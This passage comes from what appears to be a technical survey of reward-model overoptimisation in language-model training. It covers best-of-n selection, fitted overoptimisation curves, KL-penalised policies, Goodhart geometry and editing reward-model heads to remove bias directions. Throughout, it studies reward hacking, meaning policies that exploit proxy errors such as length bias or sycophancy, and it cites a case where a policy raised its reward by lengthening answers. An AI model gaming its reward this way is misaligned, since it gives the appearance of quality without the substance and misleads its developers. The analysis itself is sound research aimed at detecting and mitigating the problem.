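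If the error is independent of V and has a tail lighter than any exponential, as a Gaussian does, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit. If the error is independent but sufficiently heavy-tailed, and V has a much lighter tail, the average true reward returns to its value before selection. A very large sum of two such variables almost always comes from one extreme error rather than two fairly large terms, so the true reward of the selected completion is close to a random draw.

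A small example shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward, a standard normal variable, except that one completion in 100 gets a huge bonus regardless of its quality. The sizes of these bonuses vary far more than the true reward does. With probability 0.99ⁿ, none of the n completions has a bonus, and the system returns the best one. Otherwise it returns the completion with the largest bonus, whose true reward averages zero. The expected gain is therefore

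0.99ⁿ · mₙ,

which is 1.50 at n = 16, peaks at about 1.53 near n = 22, and falls to 0.92 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 500.

The gain shrinks to nothing but never becomes negative, and this holds for any error that is independent of the true reward. Let p(v) be the probability that a completion with true reward v wins. If the error is independent, a higher v can only help, so p(v) never decreases as v rises. The expected true reward of the winner is

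E[V] + n · Cov(V, p(V)),

and the covariance of a variable with a non-decreasing function of itself is never negative. Independent errors, however extreme, can cancel everything that selection gains but cannot push the true reward below its starting average.

For a fall below the start, large errors must go with low quality. If the true reward also rises at first, this must be a feature of extreme completions in particular, because among ordinary ones the proxy still has to favour quality. Length is a natural candidate. Keep the learned head ŵ = (1, 0.5) and the variances (1, 16), but let the true reward be accuracy minus 0.02 times the squared distance from the average length. An answer 4 units (one standard deviation) longer or shorter than average loses 0.32, and one 8 units away loses 1.28. Measured from its starting average, the true reward of the proxy's choice is then

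0.447mₙ − 0.256(qₙ − 1),

where qₙ is the expected square of the largest of n standard normal variables. The first term is the gain in accuracy, as before. The second is the growing cost of excessive length.

| n | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward relative to the start | 0.32 | 0.17 | −0.28 | −1.02 |

Nothing here is more than mildly heavy-tailed, and the true and proxy rewards still have a positive correlation of 0.41. A test on ordinary pairs would show that the reward model is mediocre but useful. But once the system uses it to choose among 100 answers, the chosen answers are worse than average.

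An error can also depend on the true reward without being biased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal and the error has mean zero at every value of V, with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. Extremely high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from completions of middling quality, so the true reward stops growing as selection increases. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the better completions within that range. With either limit, more selection can stop helping even when proxy rewards are right on average at every level of quality.

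Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but found no rewards large enough to offset how improbable those sequences were.

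This evidence is about the proxy reward, and inferring from it that the error has light tails is reasonable but uncertain. For two linear heads on one backbone, the error is (ŵ − w*) · φ, so it can be heavy-tailed only if the features φ are heavy-tailed along the direction ŵ − w*. Samples of this size also give little information about events rarer than one in tens of thousands. If the error does have light tails, dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause of the observed falls.

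### Fitted curves for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of these falls in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which served as the gold standard, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then increased the proxy reward, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

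They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, this follows from n alone. Rank all possible completions by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be the share that a given completion beats. Ordinary sampling makes u uniform, while the winner of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

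With d = √KL, and gold scores measured from the original model's average, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. (Gao and colleagues note that this second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

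They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. This was an advance prediction, but a smaller extrapolation than it appears, because multiplying n by 60 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The length example suggests why the best-of-n curve has this shape. For large n, mₙ and d are both roughly proportional to √(log n), while qₙ grows like log n. If selecting by a proxy produces a gain linear in the score minus a loss quadratic in it, the net gain is therefore approximately d(α − βd). In the purely Gaussian model, β is zero. Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants similarly, linking the shortfall in α to noise in the proxy, which takes up a fixed share of the selection, and attributing β mostly to completions unlike those on which the reward model trained. In their example, a reward model trains on data in which longer answers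 are better, learns that rule, and then applies it to lengths at which it no longer holds.

Larger reward models had smaller β for both methods, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL divergence and a higher value. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

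Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. Their gold scores were much more similar when compared at equal proxy reward.

Kwa and colleagues attribute these falls to dependence between error and quality, because the open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. The curves also treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they miss any error it shares with the proxies, such as scoring confident wording too highly. Measured against human judgments, the fall could start earlier.

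### When good completions are rare

The fitted curves describe one set of experiments. Huang and colleagues instead ask what best-of-n can guarantee when we know only the proxy's average error. They define ε² as the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the language model's completions to a prompt, with both rewards between 0 and a maximum R.

The guarantee also depends on how likely the language model is to generate good completions. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π* and define

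C = average over π*'s completions of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

They call C coverage. Here the term concerns the completions that the language model generates, whereas earlier it concerned the comparisons that trained the head. A large C means that good completions are rare. If the language model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and π* generates only those correct answers, in the same proportions, every ratio is 10, so C = 10.

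When n is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε), the shortfall in true reward relative to π* is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²).

The first term is the risk that none of the n completions is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss caused by the proxy's errors. Best-of-n can make a completion at most n times as likely as the language model does, so the mean squared error among selected completions is at most nε², and their average error is at most √(nε²).

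With C = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is 10/n + 0.01√n. This is 0.54 at n = 20, falls to about 0.19 near n = 160, and rises to 1.0 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing because no reward exceeds 1. The best n depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt, and a developer rarely knows them.

The true reward can keep growing with n even when the bound rises too. It does so in the running example, where the proxy has a mean squared error of 4. But Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall grows like √(nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. In these cases the proxy overrates completions that the language model seldom generates, so the errors matter only when n is large. A small average error on ordinary completions therefore doesn't rule out a fall in the true reward, because the proxy can still make large errors on rare ones.

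No method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their proxy rewards can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√(C · ε²). Best-of-n doesn't always come close to this bound. Even with the ideal n, its shortfall can shrink only like ε^(2/3), so cutting the proxy's error by a factor of 1,000 may cut the shortfall by only a factor of 100. It does better when no single completion is much more likely under π* than under the language model. In the example with 10% correct answers, the largest ratio of these two probabilities is also 10, and about 46 completions are enough to come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

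The weakness comes from making n do two jobs. A larger n finds better completions, but it also favours extreme proxy rewards more strongly. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism, which draws a completion with probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ).

A constant β sets how cautious the choice is, and the method calculates the cutoff λ from β and a sample of proxy rewards. Suppose the language model generates only the completions A, B, C and D from the earlier table, equally often, with learned scores of 1.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.25. With β = 0.25, the cutoff is 1.25. The method returns B three quarters of the time and A one quarter of the time, while best-of-n with a large n almost always returns B. Increasing n only brings the method closer to these probabilities. The method's average true reward is 1.625, compared with 1.5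 for B, because A happens to have the higher true reward.

With the right β, which depends on C and ε, this method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. For any fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed nearly level or rose as n increased, and in several cases the method beat best-of-n at its best n. Yu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, consider it too conservative. They read the same results as showing that it struggles to beat a well-tuned best-of-n for most combinations of language model and reward model.

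Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried another cautious method. As Yu and colleagues describe it, they penalize KL divergence when selecting a completion, or approximate this by drawing a random, Poisson-distributed number of completions and taking the best. Yu and colleagues report only limited improvement over best-of-n. A plausible reason they give is that the KL divergence of best-of-n is already below log n, or 6.2 at n = 512, so a penalty can reduce it only a little unless n is enormous. The accuracy losses at n = 512 occurred despite this small divergence.

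## Training a policy against an imperfect head

Best-of-n can only select among completions the language model already produces, whereas training changes the model's output. Rare features can become typical, and the proxy then scores completions unlike those it was tested on. How much the model changes depends on the KL penalty β.

### How far the optimal policy moves

As noted earlier, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the original probability of each completion by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. This operation is an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. If π̂ is the tilted policy and Z its rescaling constant, the objective for any policy π equals

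β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π = π̂.

Now let the features be Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ. The tilt adds ŵ · φ/β to the logarithm of their density. Completing the square shows that the new distribution is also Gaussian, with the same covariance and with mean m + Σŵ/β. The average true reward therefore rises by

w* · Σŵ/β = ρ · s* · ŝ/β,

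where s* and ŝ are again the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared shift, measured in standard deviations, which here is ŝ²/(2β²). So ŝ/β = √(2·KL), and

true gain = ρ · s* · √(2·KL).

Training with the true head to the same KL divergence would gain s* · √(2·KL), so training with the proxy again achieves a fraction ρ of the best possible gain. For w* = (1, 0), ŵ = (1, 0.5) and variances (1, 16), ρ is 0.447 and the averages change as follows.

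| β | Accuracy (true reward) | Length | Proxy reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | +4 | +2.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | +1 | +8 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +16 | +10 | 10 |

Best-of-n is nearly as efficient as this optimum. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 and gains 0.79 units of accuracy, compared with 0.86 for the optimal policy at the same divergence. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task, and found that best-of-n came close to that limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search over settings. Actual training therefore changes the policy in ways that do not raise even the proxy reward, and the Gaussian formula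 describes a more efficient optimiser than developers have.

Aouad and colleagues avoided this problem by reweighting samples from the original model by exp(r̂/β) to simulate the ideal, instead of training a policy. With both this reweighting and best-of-n, the best gold reward they could reach grew like a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and a and b are constants.

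Besides ignoring the optimiser's weaknesses, the formula treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. The formula also puts no limit on how far the feature mean can move. At β = 0.5 the average answer is four standard deviations longer than before, and a Gaussian fitted to ordinary answers describes such answers poorly.

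### When training lowers the true reward

Accuracy and length were uncorrelated in this example. If their covariance is instead c, the feature mean moves by (1 + 0.5c, 8 + c)/β. The true reward depends only on accuracy, the first entry, so it falls when c is below −2, which is a correlation below −0.5. At c = −3, the proxy reward rises by 2/β while accuracy falls by 0.5/β. This happens even though the proxy weights accuracy correctly, because the added length raises the proxy reward by more than the lost accuracy lowers it.

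A developer who samples completions before training can measure c. The trouble is that c may change as the policy moves. A small reduction in β raises 1/β by some amount h, and each completion's probability changes by a factor of about 1 + h(r̂ − average r̂). The average true reward then changes by

h × (covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy).

The covariance under the original policy thus determines only the first step.

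In the earlier example with a penalty for unusual length, the true reward was accuracy minus 0.02 times the squared distance from the original average length. The covariance of the true and proxy rewards is 1 − 0.32μ, where μ is how far the average length has risen. It starts at 1 and reaches zero at μ = 3.1, less than one standard deviation of length. At that point the covariance between the true reward and length is −2, the same threshold as before. Overall, the true reward changes by

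1/β − 1.28/β²,

so it peaks at β = 2.56 and drops below its starting value once β is under 1.28. Before training, the two rewards had a positive correlation of 0.41.

How much can a correlation measured before training guarantee? *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* contains a theorem on this. It considers every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the original policy. If the new policy raises the proxy by δ of its original standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

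s* · [ρδ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − δ²)].

Here χ² is the squared ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over the original policy's completions, minus 1. For the Gaussian tilt, δ² = 2·KL and χ² = exp(2·KL) − 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.53s* at a KL divergence of 0.5 and falls to zero near 1.4. At 2, a loss of 1.27s* is possible under the theorem, while the Gaussian formula gives a gain of 1.8s*. The two results differ because, in the worst case, true reward is lowest on completions that the new policy makes far more common, and these hardly affected the original correlation.

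### Predicting the change from the original model's completions

The small steps add up to an exact formula that requires no samples from the trained policy. Under the tilt, the average true reward V is the original average of V · exp(r̂/β)/Z. The factor exp(r̂/β)/Z averages 1 under the original model, so the gain is

Cov_ref(V, exp(r̂/β)/Z).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this identity for any reward, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves it for any measurable behaviour of the policy. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive, even if its covariance with the reward itself is not. The two conditions nearly agree when β is large, but when β is small, the few highest-scoring completions dominate the covariance with the exponentiated reward. In the unusual-length example at β = 1, the true reward's covariance with the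 proxy is +1 before training, but its covariance with exp(r̂)/Z is −0.28, so training lowers the average true reward by 0.28.

This suggests that a developer could make a forecast with little effort by obtaining true rewards for completions from the original model and calculating the covariance. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, which used one reward for both training and measurement, fewer than 1,000 completions per prompt were usually enough, but a small penalty required more because the samples are weighted unequally. In the Gaussian case, 1,000 samples are equivalent to only about 1,000/exp(2·KL) equally weighted ones, which in the running example is 287 at β = 2 and 7 at β = 1. The forecast therefore becomes unreliable for larger changes to the policy, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast.

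Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. Subtracting one gain from the other gives the loss from the proxy:

Cov_ref(V, exp(V/β)/Z* − exp(r̂/β)/Ẑ),

where Z* and Ẑ are the two rescaling constants. The formula assumes that both policies are exactly optimal for the same β. Its authors conclude that the proxy's error does exponentially more damage as β shrinks. The formula is exact, but this conclusion doesn't hold in general. In the running example with uncorrelated features, both policies gain 1/β in accuracy, so the loss is zero for every β. The proxy's larger scale compensates for its wrong direction, at five times the KL divergence and with answers 8/β units longer. Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence reveals the loss that comparing them at the same β hides.

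### The geometry of Goodhart's law

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain, without assuming Gaussian features, how the true reward can rise and then fall. For an agent in an environment with finitely many states, they represent each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected total reward is the inner product of this list with the rewards. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the expected totals of the true and proxy rewards are both linear on it.

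For a language model that answers one prompt, the list is just the probability of each completion. Suppose there are three.

| Completion | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The possible policies form a triangle with one completion at each corner. Start in the middle, with equal probabilities, and keep moving in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. This changes the probabilities of A, B and C in the proportions 3, 2 and −5, their proxy rewards minus the average of 5. The path meets the edge of the triangle when C's probability reaches zero, at 53% for A and 47% for B. By then the average true reward has risen from 2 to 2.93. From there the path can only follow the edge, and since the proxy prefers A, it ends at the corner where the true reward is 2 again. (The exponential tilt follows a smoother path, with a peak of about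 2.74 near β = 2.4.)

By the same argument, the true reward must rise at first whenever the angle between the true and proxy rewards is below 90 degrees and the starting policy lies inside the polytope. At each face it reaches, the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after projecting both reward vectors onto the directions in which policies can actually differ. In the example, the angle is 36.6 degrees.

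They also derive a stopping rule. If the angle is at most θ, optimisation should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy vector. In the triangle, that length is 6.16, which is also the initial rate of gain, so θ = 36.6 degrees gives a threshold of 3.68. The rate along the edge is only 0.71, so the rule stops optimisation at the corner of the path, where the true reward peaks.

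In experiments on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against a fall in any reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops while the true reward would still have risen.

The guarantee depends on a correct bound θ. For a language model, such a bound would be hard to find and probably not very informative because the projected angle, like the plain angle between two heads, gives equal weight to every possible string of tokens, including the vast majority that no policy would ever write. The turn at the boundary is a more useful idea. Once a policy has eliminated answers that are bad under both rewards, exploiting the proxy's errors may be the only way left to raise the proxy reward.

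### What ranking accuracy predicts

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out examples in which it scores the preferred completion above every rejected one. With one rejected completion per example, Gaussian features and labels that follow the true ranking, this accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where arccos(ρ)/π is the disagreement rate given earlier. The learned head in the running example has an accuracy of 98.4% on completions with feature variances (1, 0.01) and 64.8% on completions with variances (1, 16).

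Accuracy rises by 1/β in both cases, because the gain is ρ · s* · ŝ/β and the larger spread of the scores in the second case makes up for the lower correlation. As a side effect, training at β = 1 also increases the average length, by 0.005 units in the first case and by 8 in the second. Ranking accuracy depends on ρ alone, so it does not reflect the scale of the scores, which helps to determine how far training moves the policy.

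In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues analyse the effect of scale on policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. These methods make completions more likely if they score above the policy's current average, so the policy hardly changes if all its completions score nearly the same. They prove that low reward variance under the initial policy makes both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly.

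In the simplest example, dividing a head's output by 100 leaves its ranking accuracy unchanged but shrinks each unpenalised update a hundredfold. GRPO normally removes this effect of scale by dividing rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt. The paper concludes that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another, because different policies produce different completions. High variance isn't good in itself, however. In the running example with variances (1, 16), four fifths of the proxy's variance comes from length.

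### Errors that speed up training

Some errors in the proxy reward can even be useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training on a single prompt, with exact gradients and a simple softmax policy. If the feature vectors of the completions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the unnormalised log probability of completion y grows at the rate

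π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

Because of the factor π(y), a common completion with a good score can grow much faster than a rare one with the best score. Shang and colleagues use rewards of 1 for the best completion, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the best has probability 0.01, the mediocre one has 0.2, and 79 others have 0.01 each, the average reward is −0.62. The rate is then 0.284 for the mediocre completion and 0.016 for the best one, whose probability falls at first. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre completion at −1, only the best completion scores above average, and training moves probability straight to it. By the theorem, this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best completion is rare enough at the start.

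The same rate explains why other errors are harmless. A bad completion that scores too high, but still below the policy's average, does not gain probability. An error on a very rare completion has little effect within a fixed training time, because π(y) is tiny. Such an error can matter at the optimum, where the exponential tilt favours rare completions with high scores. At β = 0.1, a completion with probability one in a million and a score 2 above all others would become 485 times as likely as the others combined. But training may stop long before the policy has found such a completion. The harmful errors are high scores for bad completions and middling scores for common bad completions, which the policy can keep producing for a long time.

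The theory assumes that completions have perpendicular features, which is a strong assumption for a language model. When the features of the mediocre and best completions point in similar directions, moving the policy towards the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely, and the delay may disappear.

An experiment on partial credit by Shang and colleagues supports the main idea. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints on its answers at once. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both let it learn both. When the constraints were similarly difficult at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

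They then tested whether ranking accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores mistakes on examples where every rejected completion scores below the policy's average. This modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did. But every version of accuracy had a rank correlation with the gain below 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

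### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The best evidence that benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use comes from selecting among completions from a fixed policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 completions from one Tulu model on seven sets of tasks. Each reward model's average result correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The models differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark can separate two good reward models.

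Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model using PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which scored about the same as a Tulu model trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model (60.3). But policies did significantly worse when the reward model's base model or training prompts did not match the policy's, and a different base model had the strongest effect. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

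Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted selection well and training poorly. A reward model that shares the policy's lineage may have better features for the text that the policy writes, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The experiment probably understates overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later fall in performance.

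*R-Align* (2026) follows training past that point. The paper compares two reward models that write out a judgement instead of using a head, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Training the same Qwen3-8B policy with either one raised the reward steadily, but the policy's results on other tasks kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. This shows that benchmark accuracy can fail to predict how well a reward model will train a policy, but a single pair of reward models can't show how often that happens.

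*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a series of reasoning models, likewise found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better chat model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward partly by making answers longer, a real case of the error invented for the running example. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, lengths were much more stable and the final policy was better.

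### Measuring agreement as the policy changes

Since the covariance under the current policy determines the next step, one remedy is to keep measuring it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) proposes a version that uses advantages, where a completion's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward for the same prompt. The correlation between proxy and true advantages is computed for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. For a single prompt with linear rewards, this is the head correlation ρ under the current policy. The measure excludes reward differences between prompts, which would affect a correlation of raw rewards pooled over prompts but cancel when completions for the same prompt are compared.

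Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, using scores from stronger Claude models as the true reward. Among proxies built by similar methods, those that initially correlated better with the true reward usually led to better policies. The correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to overoptimise. The evidence covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

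In some later rounds, the expert reward fell even though the correlation was positive. Averaging correlations may be part of the reason, because it gives every prompt the same weight, however widely its true rewards vary. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 on three prompts and −0.3 on a fourth, where the true rewards vary ten times as widely. The average correlation is 0.3, but if the proxy rewards are equally spread on all four prompts, the average covariance is negative, so the next step lowers the true reward. Averaging the covariances instead would detect this problem. Neither average would show whether the policy has replaced one bias with another.

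The measurement also requires many expert scores. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert-scored completions for a clean estimate, for example 16 for each of 50 prompts, and the estimate applies only to the policy that wrote them. Fresh expert scores can also update the proxy, but the benefit may be short-lived. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model with a scalar head on the expert's numerical scores, each update sharply raised the correlation for the current policy, but the policy overoptimised the new proxy within 200 training steps. Reward models trained to reproduce the expert's full written judgements resisted overoptimisation for much longer.

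## Feature directions behind known reward-model errors, and attempts to remove them

Known reward-model errors include length bias, style bias, overconfidence, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and position bias (dependence on the order in which a question lists its options). Preference comparisons rarely separate these traits completely from quality, so the fitted head may reward them. If a trait corresponds to one direction in the features, a developer can change the head so that movement along that direction no longer affects the score. The change takes one line of arithmetic and no training, but its effect depends on what else that direction represents.

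### Deleting a direction from a head

For a direction v of length 1, w · v is the change in score when the features move one unit along v. The edit

w_new = w − α(w · v)v

multiplies this sensitivity by 1 − α and leaves the response to every perpendicular direction as it was. At α = 1 the sensitivity is zero. At α = 1.25 a reward becomes a penalty a quarter as large.

For the toy head from the first section, w = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the inner product w · v is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9. With α = 1, the edit subtracts 1.9 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.14, 0, 1.52) from w. The new head is (−0.64, −1.0, 0.48), and its inner product with v is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, as intended.

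The edit changes the sign of the first weight because it spreads the correction over every feature in v, even though most of the sensitivity to v came from the third feature. The two responses in the toy comparison don't differ in the third feature, since Δ = (1.0, −0.5, 0), but the edit still changes their margin from 1.0 to −0.14, which reverses the preference between them.

With several directions, the edit becomes w − αPw, where P projects onto the subspace that the directions span. For v₁ = (0, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), that subspace contains every vector whose first entry is zero, so Pw = (0, −1.0, 2.0) and setting α = 1 leaves (0.5, 0, 0). Subtracting a separate correction for each direction would leave (0.5, −0.6, 1.2), which still responds to both directions because they are not orthogonal.

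Some researchers remove the direction from the features instead. For a linear head, this is equivalent to replacing the weights with w_new, since w · (φ − α(v · φ)v) = w_new · φ. The methods differ in how they find v.

### Directions from pairs that fool the model

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) take feature directions from a reward model's mistakes. They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs on law and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer at about the same length, introducing one flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test, or the loss of a caveat like "likely". Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following.

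Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters ranked the good answer first in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Accuracy varied widely between flaws. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, ranked the good answer above every answer that reversed the burden of proof, but above only 21% of those that dropped a caveat.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which it did worst in a training set of 157 pairs. For each kind, they took the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, averaged φ(flawed) − φ(good), and scaled the result to length 1. They then replaced w with w − αPw, where P projects onto the span of these directions. They chose α for each model on separate pairs, while monitoring its accuracy on RM-Bench, a general benchmark. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

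| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws, before | Targeted flaws, after | Other flaws, before | Other flaws, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
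| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted flaws, but their results by model average 24.0. They also report that accuracy on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but it fell slightly for three. Some individual categories had larger drops. Skywork-Llama-3.1 and the larger InternLM2 each lost almost five points on polished answers with hidden errors. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the edit reduced GRM's accuracy in mathematics from 36.2% to 28.9% and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy in code from 44.2% to 37.1%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench still rose for seven of the eight models, with the largest gain for RM-Mistral, from 44.4% to 65.1%. These gains may be slightly overstated because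 Liu and colleagues chose α partly based on RM-Bench.

Every chosen α is above 1, so the edited heads penalise the directions rather than just removing their effect. This makes sense because at α = 1 the flawed and good answers get the same average score across the fooled pairs, which leaves many individual pairs ranked wrongly.

The edit also beat fine-tuning by 13.7 points, by the paper's count. The fine-tuning used the same 157 pairs mixed with general preference data, but it kept the head frozen and ran for fewer than 180 updates at a low learning rate, so the comparison provides little evidence about what fine-tuning can do.

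Part of what the edit removes is style. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by contrasting the longest quarter of good answers with the shortest quarter, and its cosine similarity with the failure directions averaged 0.40. Deleting only the style part of each failure direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Deleting only the rest raised it by 5.3 points, and deleting the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the features interact. A simpler explanation is that ranking accuracy changes only when the difference between two answers' rewards changes sign. If style and the rest each contribute 0.5 to a flawed answer's lead of 1.0, removing either one leaves the flawed answer ahead.

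### What a direction found from failures contains

A fooled pair is by definition one with w · Δ > 0, where Δ is now flawed minus good. The average over such pairs must therefore point partly along the head, whatever caused the mistakes. For Gaussian differences with mean μ and covariance S, the average over fooled pairs is

μ + c · Sw, with c > 0.

The first term is the typical effect of the flaw. The second comes from the selection alone and contains everything that raises the score, including features the head correctly rewards.

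Suppose the first feature is the backbone's noisy measure of accuracy and the second is length. Good answers average one unit higher than flawed ones on the first feature and are equally long on average, and both differences have variance 1. A head with weights (1, 0.5) misranks 18.6% of pairs. In those pairs, the flawed answer is on average 0.64 units longer but also 0.29 units higher on the accuracy feature, because the head tends to misrank pairs in which that feature is wrong. Removing the direction of this average difference from the head leaves weights of (0.65, −0.29). The weight on accuracy has shrunk, and length now carries a penalty almost as large, relative to that weight, as the original bonus. The error rate falls only to 18.1%, whereas setting the length weight to zero would have reduced it to 15.9%.

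Averaging over all pairs would be worse, because the mean difference would then be (−1, 0), which is the quality difference itself. Deleting it would leave a head that ranks by length alone.

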